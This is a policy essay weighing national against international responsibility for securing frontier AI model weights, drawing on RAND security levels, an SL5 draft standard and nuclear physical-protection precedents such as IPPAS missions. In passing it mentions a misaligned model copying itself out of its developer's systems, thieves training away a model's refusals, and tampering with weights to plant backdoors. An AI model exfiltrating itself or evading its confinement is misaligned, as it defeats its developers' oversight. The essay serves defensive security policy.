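# Protecting frontier AI model weights: a national or an international responsibility?

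## Model weights, how they are stolen and who protects them today

The core of an AI model such as GPT-4 or Claude is a file of numbers, the model's weights. The numbers start out random, and training adjusts them until the model predicts text well or solves the problems its developer sets. Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav, two security researchers, told SecurityWeek in June 2024 that "model weights" is a casual name for all of a model's trainable parameters, which amounts to everything the model has learned. Anyone who copies the file and has the computers to run it can use the model.

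Today, the companies that train frontier models, meaning models at or near the best general capability of their time, are mostly responsible for protecting the model weights. National governments help and, in some cases, regulate. Some people who work on AI governance want an international agency to share the responsibility. Others think this would only give thieves another place to steal the weights from.

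### What a thief gets

Most of the vocabulary in this debate comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Lahav and others, published by the American research organization RAND. *Securing AI Model Weights* focuses on the weights because they are the product of all the expensive parts of developing a model, including chips, data and algorithmic improvements. RAND cited estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost about half a cent per thousand tokens at the time (a token is roughly three quarters of a word). Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but RAND thought an attacker might work it out from the weights.

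Theft is a commercial loss for the developer, which no longer has the model to itself. Everyone else loses the protection of the developer's safeguards. A developer that sells access over the internet can watch for dangerous requests, block them and close accounts, but these controls run on its own computers and don't apply to a copy running on the thief's. The stolen model is still trained to refuse certain requests, but that behavior is stored in the weights, so whoever holds them can train it away.

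Nor can the developer get the model back. Copying leaves the original where it was, so nothing goes missing, and a victim may take years to notice. Even then nobody can say how many further copies exist, and better locks do nothing about them. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly; it pointed to press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. (Some developers publish their weights on purpose. RAND left those open-weight models out, because guarding one copy of a public file is pointless.)

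### Thirty-eight ways in, five levels of defense

RAND's team interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff of frontier AI companies, and listed 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Many are mundane. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, for which a fix had been available for more than two years. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The list also includes bribery, extortion, getting an accomplice hired, armed break-in and military takeover. Closing one route leaves the others open, so a company with superb network defenses can still have its weights stolen from a forgotten second copy.

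The team then sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. It asked the experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack would be for each class against a technology company with ordinary security. They rated eight of the 38 attacks as likely infeasible for the three weakest classes and feasible for states. RAND built its security levels, SL1 to SL5, from these scores. Each level is the protection that should stop the attacker class of the same number. A defensive measure generally first appears at the level matching the weakest attacker class that could carry out the attack it blocks.

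| Level | Attackers it should stop | One control from RAND's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs: hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication, so that a stolen password alone is not enough |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights sit only on servers, never on local devices |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, the company's own insiders | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
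| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state agencies | Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave the weight storage |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Outside production use, weights sit on a completely isolated network |

Each level includes the controls of the levels below it, and the cost rises steeply. RAND called for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because it assumed that a state with a stock of zero-days (software flaws still unknown to the vendor) would get through some of them.

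The SL4 cap relies on the size of frontier weights, which run to terabytes. If data can leave the storage system at only one megabyte per second, a terabyte takes about eleven and a half days to copy out, and defenders have that long to notice. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about the cap. Some thought it an excellent tool with little downside, while others expected it to stop no attackers and severely hamper legitimate work.

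That disagreement was typical of the higher levels, whereas the experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. On the top two levels, their views ranged from "the SL3 controls would stop everyone" to "no system can seriously hinder a top state". The experts therefore agreed least on the levels that matter most for a dispute about states. RAND judged that nobody could reach SL5 in 2024 and that reaching it would likely require help from the national security community.

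RAND's analysis mostly considered theft by a foreign state acting in secret. RAND warned that a company will find its weights much harder to secure than the security levels imply if its country's intelligence services have a history of using state power against domestic organizations. This bears directly on whether protection should be a national responsibility, because in such a country the state that protects the weights might also steal them.

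### From benchmarks to standards

RAND offered its 2024 benchmarks as guidance, not as a complete standard. In August 2026 it published a more detailed report on one level, *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*. The report sets out 262 controls, adapted from the catalog SP 800-53 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), against 31 attack vectors that RAND rates as highly feasible. RAND designed the controls for a company to put in place step by step within six to twelve months. An auditor can check them one at a time, which is impossible with a goal as broad as "stops crime syndicates". Passing all 262 would not by itself show that a company could stop crime syndicates, and SL3 by definition does not cover attacks by states.

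*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from March 2026, deals with attacks by states. Its assumed attacker is comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft was written for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that brings together security engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and data center operators. The design has an outer zone where researchers and internal AI systems work on a network with no connection to the outside world. The inner zone consists of "weight enclaves", each in a single building, where only tested and cryptographically signed code may run. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth is meant to keep the weights in even if every other defense fails.

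Any transfer above the bandwidth limit has to travel on encrypted physical media, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites. They also acknowledge that some of the protections they call for do not exist yet. For instance, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's processor to isolate their memory, and commercial threat models leave out physical attacks on the chip. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

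Two features of the draft matter for any international version. First, the standards it uses are American: the NIST catalog, the US intelligence community's directive for building secure rooms, and National Security Agency rules on encryptors. An agency that adopted the draft unchanged would be asking other states to build to US intelligence specifications. Second, the draft lets a company approve its own facilities, since the accrediting authority is the company's chief security officer or site security manager.

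The Task Force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to activate it within six months of deciding to. According to MATS, a research training program, the team is now prototyping mock SL5 data centers with frontier labs. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes adding a national American program covering hardware, software, personnel and facilities.

*AI Integrity* (2026) extends the scale beyond theft. It uses SL4 and SL5 as the basis for protection against tampering, where an intruder alters the weights instead of stealing them, for example to plant a backdoor. It proposes that NIST and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation write voluntary standards for this protection. NIST is still at an early stage of adapting its own catalog to AI. It published a concept paper in August 2025 and took initial comments on an outline, which dealt with predictive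 AI, until February 2026. NIST says organizations are not required to use the results.

### What developers say, and who checks

Anthropic has published a good deal about its own security. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced stricter protection for the weights of Claude Opus 4 against non-state thieves, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must authorize sensitive access. The goal is close to that of RAND's SL3, though the two companies' levels do not match exactly. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has an appendix that gives an overview of its weight security and describes some notable controls.

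By the summer the company had revised that part of its reporting. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the latest edition, identifies offensive cyber capability as the biggest cause of changes in the report, including its appendix on weight security, even though hacking is not one of the four threat models in the company's policy. If models make hacking easier, RAND's feasibility scores will become outdated, because they describe what each class of attacker could do in 2024. A criminal group with a strong model may now belong one class higher.

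For OpenAI, the available public statement is old. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes a developer, presumably OpenAI because its technology partner is Microsoft, as saying that it gives outsiders access to its most capable models only through an online interface, to keep the weights under control. The statement describes an access policy but not which attackers the company could withstand.

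Indirect evidence also suggests that most frontier labs are probably past the basics but short of SL5. OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief both contributed to the SL5 draft, though they may not endorse all of it, and the project presupposes that labs have yet to reach SL5. In a later report that applies the same five-level scheme to algorithmic insights, RAND thought that most frontier developers might already be taking the measures of the lower levels. This evidence does not show where labs stand between those points, which is most of what a government or a rival would want to know.

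Outside checks on Anthropic's risk reports are patchy. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold it to its public mission, can now demand an outside audit of the reports but has not done so, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's section on automated research, which did not cover weight security. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case, even though METR had seen non-public material.

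Developers have a reasonable case for keeping their defenses secret, since a published list of controls would help attackers get around them. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, suggest leaving security vulnerabilities out of public documents and disclosing them to auditors instead. Somebody would then have to appoint the auditors and give them a standard to audit against.

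### Safety, security and safeguards

Proposals for an international agency often conflate three jobs that the nuclear field keeps separate. *Safety* means preventing accidents, such as a reactor meltdown or an AI model causing unintended harm. *Security* means stopping thieves and saboteurs. *Safeguards*, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses the term, means checking whether a state itself is diverting nuclear material to weapons, by accounting for the material and inspecting the state's sites.

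AI companies have made these terms less clear. Anthropic's "AI Safety Level 3" contained a security standard, and developers commonly use "safeguards" to mean the filters that block dangerous requests, which are unrelated to verifying states' compliance. Safety and security also overlap in substance. Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned model that copies itself out of its developer's systems as a kind of insider threat, and Anthropic, in another of its risk documents, groups weight security with the sandboxes that confine its own models.

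Security reviews and safeguards inspections need to be distinguished more carefully, because the inspected state has different interests in each. A state that invites experts to review its security wants them to find weaknesses, since both sides want to prevent theft. In a safeguards inspection, the state itself is the suspect and may want to show as little as possible. An agency that used the same staff for both jobs would be asking a state to reveal the weak points in its defenses to people who also try to catch it cheating.

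### Four functions for an international body

"International responsibility" for weights can mean four quite different things, and an agency could take on one without the rest.

It could set the standard by writing down what a company must do to protect a given model. RAND and the SL5 Task Force already do this without an official mandate. The work requires expertise and some agreement about attackers, but no access to anyone's secrets.

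It could **review** how a company or a state meets the standard and report its findings. The risk of exposure begins here, because the reviewers have to see real defenses. Their findings may still not be binding, as with the IAEA's advisory missions on physical protection (IPPAS), which take place at a state's request.

It could **enforce** the standard by imposing fines, withholding a license, or cutting off access to chips or markets. Today, national governments hold these powers, as does the European Union in Europe. RAND has looked to the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors for ways the US government could get AI developers to adopt security standards. An international body would first need states to delegate the authority to it.

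Alternatively, the agency could **hold** the weights, keeping either the file itself or a share of the key that decrypts it. It would then be a target rather than a judge of other people's security, and would have to vet its own staff and guard its own buildings against the same attacker with a billion-dollar budget.

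## Nuclear physical protection: international advice under national control

States have argued since the 1970s about who should prevent the theft of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. They left most of the responsibility with individual states, which make their own rules, guard their own sites and inspect their own operators. The IAEA writes recommendations and sends experts to advise them. Anyone who wants an international role in protecting model weights has to decide whether to copy this arrangement or ask for more, and the nuclear record shows fairly precisely where states stopped agreeing.

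### Recommendations first, then a treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 contains no rules on the physical protection of nuclear material. Its drafters worried that governments with civilian nuclear programs might use the material to build bombs. Bunn and Steinhausler note in *Guarding Nuclear Reactors and Material From Terrorists and Thieves* (autumn 2001) that nuclear terrorism did not look like a significant threat when the treaty was drafted. The treaty therefore obliged states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards against this use of the material, and left the prevention of theft to the police.

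George Bunn, who helped negotiate the NPT for the United States, describes the origin of international standards for guarding nuclear material in *Raising International Standards for Protecting Nuclear Materials from Theft and Sabotage* (Bunn, 2000). After negotiators settled the safeguards rules in 1972, experts met at the IAEA to write the standards, which the agency published in 1975 as Information Circular 225, or INFCIRC/225. They are recommendations that no state signs, and the inspectors who check a country's plutonium accounts are not instructed to check physical protections such as fences.

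The United States then proposed a treaty covering nuclear material inside countries as well as material moving between them. Important potential parties objected to the domestic coverage, so the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (CPPNM) covered civilian material only during international transport, including storage along the way. It was signed on 3 March 1980 and entered into force on 8 February 1987 (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). Under the Convention, for example, anyone storing more than two kilograms of unirradiated plutonium on such a journey must keep it in a protected area, admit only vetted people and post guards in close contact with a response force. But the Convention provides for no inspections, and Bunn estimated that it applied to only a small proportion of the world's weapons-usable material, and usually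 only briefly.

Governments chose how to protect everything else, apart from what supplier states such as the United States asked of their customers. In 1997, experts from 19 countries described their national practices at two conferences, and these varied widely. Ten countries saw a threat from terrorists, five from ordinary thieves and five from saboteurs. Only Russia and the United States reported all three, and seven countries gave no information. Four said they required vehicle barriers. A Japanese expert said that his country had no specific measures against insiders, which a compatriot attributed to a homogeneous society and good policing. Russia's regulator had reviewed the known thefts at the facilities it oversaw and found that every one involved an insider.

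The fourth revision of INFCIRC/225, in 1999, introduced the design basis threat, which is the attack that a facility's designers must assume they will face. Like RAND's attacker classes, it provides a standard for judging whether security is adequate. But the revision set no minimum and left every state to evaluate its own threat. Bunn thought this was a serious gap, because a bomb made from one country's badly guarded plutonium may go off in another. (A stolen model poses the same problem, because the thief can run it anywhere.) The IAEA's director general accepted the point in his preface, writing that how well a state guards its material is "not a matter of indifference to other States".

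Recommendations also become outdated. The fifth revision of the IAEA's recommendations came out in 2011, and the agency was still working on its successor when the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS 21* (2025) listed what had changed in the meantime. An interval of twelve or fourteen years may be tolerable for walls and guards, but it would be far too long for model weights if RAND's ratings of what each attacker can do are already in doubt after two years.

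### What the negotiators refused

In 1998 the United States tried to close the domestic gap with a draft revision of the CPPNM. The draft would have extended the treaty to civilian material in domestic use, storage and transport, and legally required protection at least comparable to INFCIRC/225. Each state would have had to report on its measures to the IAEA at least every five years, with review conferences to discuss the reports. But the draft included no IAEA inspections or peer review, suggested that national secrecy laws could override requests for specific information, and kept the treaty's exemption for military material.

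Around the turn of 2000, experts from about 40 countries met in Vienna to discuss whether the Convention needed amending. Belgium, France, Germany, Sweden and the UK submitted a note calling it "inopportune" to consider a revision then. They first wanted studies of how likely illicit trafficking was and what existing aid programs had achieved. All five held significant amounts of civilian plutonium, which the new duties would have covered. The other experts went along with them. The United States then dropped the five-yearly reports and was willing to settle for a promise to give INFCIRC/225 "due consideration".

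By 2001 the experts had changed their minds on half of the question, and they recommended extending the Convention to domestic material and to sabotage. Bunn and Steinhausler report three reasons for the change. All the smuggled material that the IAEA knew of seemed to have come from domestic use, storage or transport. Experts from developing countries said that without a treaty they had trouble getting protection laws and budgets through their legislatures. The amount of civilian material under safeguards had also grown sixfold since the late 1970s.

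They still opposed any amendment that would mandate international oversight, reporting requirements or peer review of how states protect their material. They also opposed any faster way to raise the standards later, so each change would need the full amendment process again. Military material stayed outside the treaty, although the IAEA's Secretariat had listed it among the three main areas of concern.

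Few of the reasons are on record. The note from the five European governments questioned whether the problem was big enough to need a new treaty. According to Bunn, some states also insisted that much of the information about physical protection must stay classified because terrorists would use it, and the experts wanted the treaty itself to keep facility details confidential. Bunn and Steinhausler offer informed guesses about the other reasons: perhaps nuclear industries in rich countries did not want the cost, perhaps some EU governments could not believe that material stolen in the Congo or Colombia would ever threaten them, and perhaps China and Russia feared inspections or having to report to other countries. They are more definite that the American experts wanted some form of verification but did not get it.

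The experts also drew up twelve principles. The IAEA's board endorsed them shortly before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the agency passed them to its General Conference as *Physical Protection Objectives and Fundamental Principles* (2001). The Conference met just after the attacks, welcomed the principles and encouraged states to apply them. Bunn and Steinhausler hoped that the attacks would reopen the argument about verification, but the Amendment that states adopted in 2005 did not require verification. Under Principle A, now part of the treaty, responsibility for a state's physical protection regime "rests entirely with that State". The Amendment did not enter into force until May 2016.

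The treaty requires each party to run a regime that protects its civilian nuclear material and facilities against theft and sabotage and that can track down missing material. Pitts-Kiefer (2016) points out that Article 14 also obliges parties to inform the IAEA of the laws and regulations that give effect to the treaty. This reporting covers the rules but not how facilities apply them. Article 16 required the parties to hold a conference to review how the treaty was working, which they did in Vienna in the spring of 2022. According to the Arms Control Association, an American nonprofit, the UN Security Council separately made the protection of nuclear material within countries a global requirement in 2004.

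States are therefore legally required to guard the material, but not to let anyone examine how they do it. After the Amendment took effect, the Arms Control Association still found "no obligatory international process" for assessing whether states meet their responsibility.

### An IPPAS mission, step by step

States did accept advice on request. The IAEA created its advisory service, IPPAS, in 1995 after a run of smuggling cases. The agency's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) Guidelines* (2014) describes the procedure, which the United States went through in 2024.

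The IAEA begins arranging a mission only after a government writes to its Division of Nuclear Security through the country's diplomatic mission (the guidelines include a template). The IAEA then appoints one of its staff as technical officer and, with the host's consent, picks a team leader from a member state. Three or four months before the mission, the two travel to the host country to agree on what the team will look at.

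The host chooses one or more of five modules: the national system of laws and regulators, a nuclear facility, transport, other radioactive material such as the sources hospitals use, and computer security, which the IAEA added in 2012. The preparatory meeting also settles which sites the team will visit and whom it will interview. The American mission covered the national system and one facility, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The facility was the Sandia Pulsed Reactor Facility – Critical Experiments in Albuquerque, New Mexico, where staff run benchmark experiments on nuclear chain reactions and give hands-on safety training.

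The host can also veto team members. The IAEA looks for experts from a variety of national traditions and sends their details to the host in advance, and the team is final only when the host formally approves it. Kathleen Heppell-Masys of Atomic Energy of Canada Limited led the nine-person team that went to the United States. The other members were experts from Argentina, Australia, the Czech Republic, Japan, Poland, Switzerland and the UK, and one member of the IAEA's staff. Nobody came from Russia or China. Under these rules, a government can refuse to show its defenses to a rival's specialists.

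Missions typically last ten working days; the American one took eleven days in all. The team reads laws and regulations, interviews regulators and operators, watches security measures in use, and meets daily to compare impressions. The IAEA asks its experts not to interrogate the people they interview.

The team compares the host's arrangements with the CPPNM, its Amendment, INFCIRC/225 and the IAEA's other top-level guidance. It makes a recommendation when it thinks the host should improve something that these documents cover, and a suggestion when its advice rests on lower-level guides or on good practice elsewhere. It records anything the host does outstandingly well as a good practice. The IAEA wants the team to be judgmental, but stresses that a mission is "not a regulatory inspection or an audit".

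The host state decides what sensitive information an IAEA review team sees, and the IAEA warns that a team may have neither the time nor the access to judge whether a facility's protection works. To judge that, the team would need to know the design basis threat, how long the barriers would delay an intruder and how fast the guards would arrive. Instead, it reviews how the host tests its own defenses. A favorable report is therefore decent evidence that a state has sensible rules and tests itself, but much weaker evidence that a determined thief would fail. A team on a similar mission to an AI company could confirm that the company tests the limits on data leaving its weight storage, without learning whether those limits would stop a thief.

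The host discusses an early version of the report with the team and must agree to every photograph and diagram. The team leader hands over a later draft at the exit meeting, and the host has four more weeks to comment. The government receives the final report about two months after the mission. The IAEA gives one copy to the host and keeps one. It classes the report as highly confidential, shows it only to staff who need to read it, and passes it to nobody else without the host's express permission. Before the team leaves the country, the technical officer collects the team's sensitive papers and destroys or returns them. The public learned that the team on the American mission had found a robust security regime and had made recommendations and suggestions, but not what they were.

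The host then decides whether to act on the advice. The IAEA offers help with training, legislation or equipment. It recommends a follow-up visit after three to five years to see what has changed, but this also takes place only if the host requests it.

### A hundred missions

The first missions went to Bulgaria and Slovenia in 1996. By September 2023 the IAEA had completed 100 missions in 60 countries, the latest in Zambia. According to the IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service*, 60 of the missions took place in Europe, 18 in Asia and the Pacific, 11 in Africa, nine in Latin America and the Caribbean and two in North America. Only 22 were follow-ups. The IAEA has since carried out the American mission as well as missions to Japan, Romania and Zimbabwe in 2024. The IAEA's *Strengthening Global Nuclear Security Through IPPAS Missions* (2025) puts the number of countries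 at "more than 60" and gives no newer total of missions. The agency has also had its own laboratories at Seibersdorf in Austria reviewed, which is a precedent for any international body that might hold model weights.

In the early years the hosts were mostly smaller and poorer states. Bunn wrote in 2000 that EU members, Japan or the United States had usually given them money for the improvements. He wanted the United States to volunteer as a host. In 1967, when American allies balked at accepting safeguards, the United States had offered to open one of its own power plants to IAEA inspection. Bunn, who was involved in the negotiations, believed that the offer had helped to persuade the allies.

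The large nuclear powers eventually requested missions too. The UK was the first weapons state to host one, in 2011, and it asked for a follow-up in 2016, according to its nuclear regulator, ONR. The United States hosted its first in 2013. By late 2016, France had also hosted a mission and China had requested one, according to *International Nuclear Security Peer Reviews* (Nilsson, Bernhard and Jorant, 2016).

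These states open only the civilian side of their nuclear programs to review. The Convention the teams measure them against excludes military material, and the American site in 2024 was a research facility, although it stands inside a laboratory that also works on nuclear weapons. A frontier AI model is harder to separate into civilian and military parts, because the same weights can serve paying customers and a defense ministry. A state that wanted to keep its military systems out of an AI review might have to exclude the whole model.

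Outsiders can hardly tell how much the missions have improved security. Nilsson and colleagues complained that the press release after a mission gives the dates and the team leader's name but usually nothing about the findings. The Netherlands, Hungary and Canada have disclosed more by publishing the results on their national regulatory systems, which are mostly not secret. The IAEA says that its advice has led to tangible improvements. The head of Finland's regulator, whose country hosted missions in 2009, 2012 and 2022, says that the latest findings are informing a new Nuclear Energy Act. These accounts come from the organizer and a satisfied host country, and no before-and-after comparison is publicly available.

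Since 2016 the IAEA has kept a database of good practices its teams find, adding each one with the host's permission. It held 532 of them in 2023, and only contact points designated by governments can open it. The agency has published a hundred in a public brochure, *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS)*, after removing sensitive details about the hosts. One site promptly disables the badges of staff who are on sick leave or a long business trip. Another has handed out playing cards with 52 safety and security tips. The weaknesses that teams find stay in the confidential reports, so states have no comparable way to learn from each other's mistakes. Nilsson and colleagues had wanted the IAEA to circulate anonymized findings about both good practices and weaknesses.

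### Why safeguards inspectors need no invitation

By contrast, a state without nuclear weapons that joins the NPT must conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA and admit its inspectors. The IAEA has both the right and the obligation to check that the state's declarations are correct and complete, and the state cannot choose to receive advice on a subject such as transport instead.

Governments accepted mandatory inspections because a check would be worthless if the suspected state could refuse it. They have been more willing to trust each other to protect nuclear material from theft. The weakness in that trust, as Bunn found, is that a state may sincerely see no threat or may lack the money to counter it, which leaves other countries carrying part of the risk.

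Safeguards also cannot replace physical protection. Inspectors who audit a facility's records will eventually notice missing material, but as Bunn and Steinhausler point out, the prospect of later discovery does little to deter a thief who plans to steal and disappear. Such an audit would not detect the copying of model weights even belatedly, because the originals stay in place.

Compulsory inspection is also not universal. The NPT does not require safeguards in the five weapons states it recognizes (China, France, Russia, the UK and the United States) or in countries outside the treaty. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are both exempt. Using safeguards as a model for inspecting AI companies would mean asking both countries to accept a duty that the NPT never placed on them.

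### Attempts to make reviews regular

The most serious attempt to move beyond occasional invitations came at the 2014 Nuclear Security Summit, where 35 countries backed a joint initiative that calls for regular peer reviews, such as IPPAS missions. The IAEA published the initiative that year as INFCIRC/869. It is a political commitment that applies only to the states that joined.

Anita Nilsson, a former director of the IAEA's Office of Nuclear Security, and her colleagues estimated how many missions regular reviews would require worldwide. They were writing for a group of experts that the Stanley Foundation (now the Stanley Center) helped to run. They proposed reviewing each country every four to six years. At least 56 countries had a nuclear program, so a five-year cycle would require about ten missions a year. They assumed that another hundred countries had strong radioactive sources and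 that a tenth of these would request a review in any given year, adding ten more. The total of 20 compares with an average of 3.6 a year between 1996 and 2016. Even so, the regular reviews would cover only national systems, and the proposal left the more than 700 individual facilities mainly to national authorities.

Qualified experts were the scarcest input. Nilsson and colleagues thought there were far too few, and that nobody had clear criteria for who counted as one. They recommended an international certificate and, more delicately, a joint security clearance process, so that hosts would trust the visiting experts. They also suggested studying how the UN's aviation agency reviews national aviation authorities. They asked states to adopt a policy of inviting nuclear reviews, but did not try to make the reviews compulsory. An equivalent program for AI would probably start with an even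 smaller pool of experts, since few people outside the labs and the intelligence agencies have worked on defenses at SL4 or SL5.

The pace has barely changed. The IAEA had carried out 74 missions by October 2016 and 100 by September 2023, an average of just under four a year over that period. The pandemic presumably prevented some missions, but hardly enough to explain why the rate is so far below 20. In its 2025 nuclear security report, the IAEA still describes its missions as taking place upon request.

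John Bernhard, a retired Danish ambassador and one of Nilsson's co-authors, was still making this point eight years later. Brill and Bernhard (2024) argued that the amended CPPNM has "the potential but not yet the processes" to deal with new threats, including cyberattacks and AI. They called for substantive work at and between the review conferences. As evidence that this was needed, they cited the Nuclear Threat Initiative's 2023 index, which found nuclear security getting worse in many countries that have nuclear facilities or weapons-usable material.

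## The case for keeping weight protection national

Governments with nuclear programs let international inspectors count their plutonium but kept the job of guarding it. Advocates of the same arrangement for model weights can argue that the case for national protection is stronger for weights than for plutonium. Security planners at nuclear sites mostly worry about terrorists, criminals and their own staff. AI companies must also worry about foreign intelligence services, which have far more money and patience and work for the same governments that would run an international agency.

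Supporters of national protection add three practical claims to that worry: only a state has the powers to stop another state's spies, a state has to answer to its own public when it fails, and a treaty body would lag behind the attackers. They can accept that governments don't protect weights well today and still hold that nobody else could do it better.

### It takes a state to stop a state

AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes how a top intelligence service could attack a company in several ways at once. Its hackers would attack the network while its case officers recruited people inside the company. Others would tamper with hardware before delivery, and specialists would study the building's power use and electromagnetic emissions for clues about the model inside. A company can hire engineers and guards, but it can't intercept a foreign agency's communications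 or search a suspect's home, and it doesn't know what its own country's spies have learned about the attack. In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Gupta reports that Brianna Rosen, formerly of the White House National Security Council, thinks the companies need classified threat assessments and specialized expertise from the US government.

A case at OpenAI shows how companies and national agencies divide the work. On September 30, 2026, staff found a recording device plugged in behind a television in an executive conference room. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026), the company used its own models to work out which employee had planted it, then went to the FBI. The FBI arrested an engineer on October 9. The charges against him are unproven, and OpenAI says it has no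 indication that he took weights. When prosecutors unsealed the complaint, investigators still did not know whether somebody else had directed him. A company can find the device and fire the employee, but finding out whether anyone sent him takes police and intelligence powers. An international agency would have had to call the same FBI. PJ Media's *FBI Arrests OpenAI Engineer Over a Hidden Listening Device* (2026) quotes the bureau's director, Kash Patel, as ranking the protection of this technology among its highest counterintelligence priorities.

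Vetting also depends on the state. A US government background check covers criminal records and finances, may include interviews with relatives and a polygraph test, and can take months or years. An international agency would have to ask each member state to vet its own nationals and then trust the results. National agencies also have experience with insider threats. Anne Neuberger became the NSA's chief risk officer after Edward Snowden, a contractor with a security clearance, leaked the agency's secrets. She told AI Frontiers that the NSA had to recognize trusted insiders as a threat. The agency began to require two authorized people to approve high-risk tasks, monitored staff for unusual behavior and ran independent audits.

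AI companies are already hiring people with this experience. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times investigation that found OpenAI recruiting from the CIA and Anthropic hiring from the intelligence community to watch its own staff. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and a former NSA director sits on its board. Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that people had sought jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to try.

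One drawback of vetting is that the US government may be unable to clear many of the top AI researchers who took their first degrees in China. By one measure, these researchers make up nearly half of the world's top AI researchers. Nevo responds in the same AI Frontiers article that most work at a lab does not require direct access to the full weights, so the strictest rules would apply only to small groups.

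The more serious problem is that national expertise, though good evidence of who could protect the weights, hasn't yet produced strong protection. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3, which is meant to stop criminals and insiders but not states. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that Reuters could not confirm the report. But Anthropic had acknowledged in August that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and state hackers using advanced methods, and said it did not believe any leading developer had reached the required level. Neuberger told the Financial Times that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

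### Rivals on the board

The IAEA's statute reserves seats on its board for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. An AI agency with the same rule would seat the United States and China, each of which has a leading AI industry and intelligence services that might want the other's models. Government Executive (2026) reports that in April the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training models on the outputs of American ones. American officials who believe this are unlikely to want Chinese officials supervising security at American labs, and Chinese officials have the same reason to keep American officials away from Chinese labs.

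This objection is strong against international custody, because a seat on the board is worth a great deal to a rival if the agency holds the weights or their keys. It hardly applies to an international standard, because a rival gains little from a seat on the board of an agency that only writes a public standard. An agency could let the host country veto reviewers, as the IAEA does. The host could then keep out the rival's experts, but the rival could still vote on the budget and the choice of director.

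National agencies can be targets too. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the government's new AI program may concentrate sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems, where attackers could go after them. Supporters of national control can argue that an international body would add another collection of secrets, since it wouldn't replace the NSA or its Chinese counterpart.

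### Who answers for a breach

If thieves took the weights from an American company after federal agencies had helped to design its defenses, Congress could summon the officials and cut their budgets, and voters could eventually remove the president. The head of an international agency answers to a board of governments, and no electorate can dismiss that board. OpenAI made a related argument in a June 2026 strategy paper. According to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, the company wants democratic governments to make the decisions about AI safety, under a binding national framework with independent audits. (The Decoder adds that such rules would also suit large, well-funded companies like OpenAI.)

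American practice in 2026 only partly bears this out. In August, the administration finished its framework for testing frontier models, but a White House official would not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Later that month, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director did not name the participating companies. In September, a group of advocacy organizations asked the president to publish the framework and argued that the government should develop it transparently (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

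The good reasons for hiding the details of a company's defenses don't obviously justify hiding the general terms of a testing program. Still, Americans who object know whom to write to, and members of Congress can demand classified briefings. This accountability argument for national control is much weaker for China, the other leading AI power, where voters can't remove the national government.

### Faster than a treaty

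A national government can act faster than a treaty process. The Amendment to the nuclear protection convention took almost eleven years to enter into force. President Trump gave his officials 60 days to design the testing framework, and they finished it about on time. In December 2026, AI companies disclosed findings that could weaken encryption. The NSA responded with an advisory two days after Anthropic announced one of them, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

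But a president can also undo policies quickly. Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI on the day he took office in January 2025, and four months later his administration dropped a rule on exporting weights. A company that has to plan an isolated data center years ahead gets little help from requirements that may not survive the next election. An international body can also do some things without a new treaty. The IAEA revises its recommendations on physical protection this way, though slowly.

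### What the US government does in 2026

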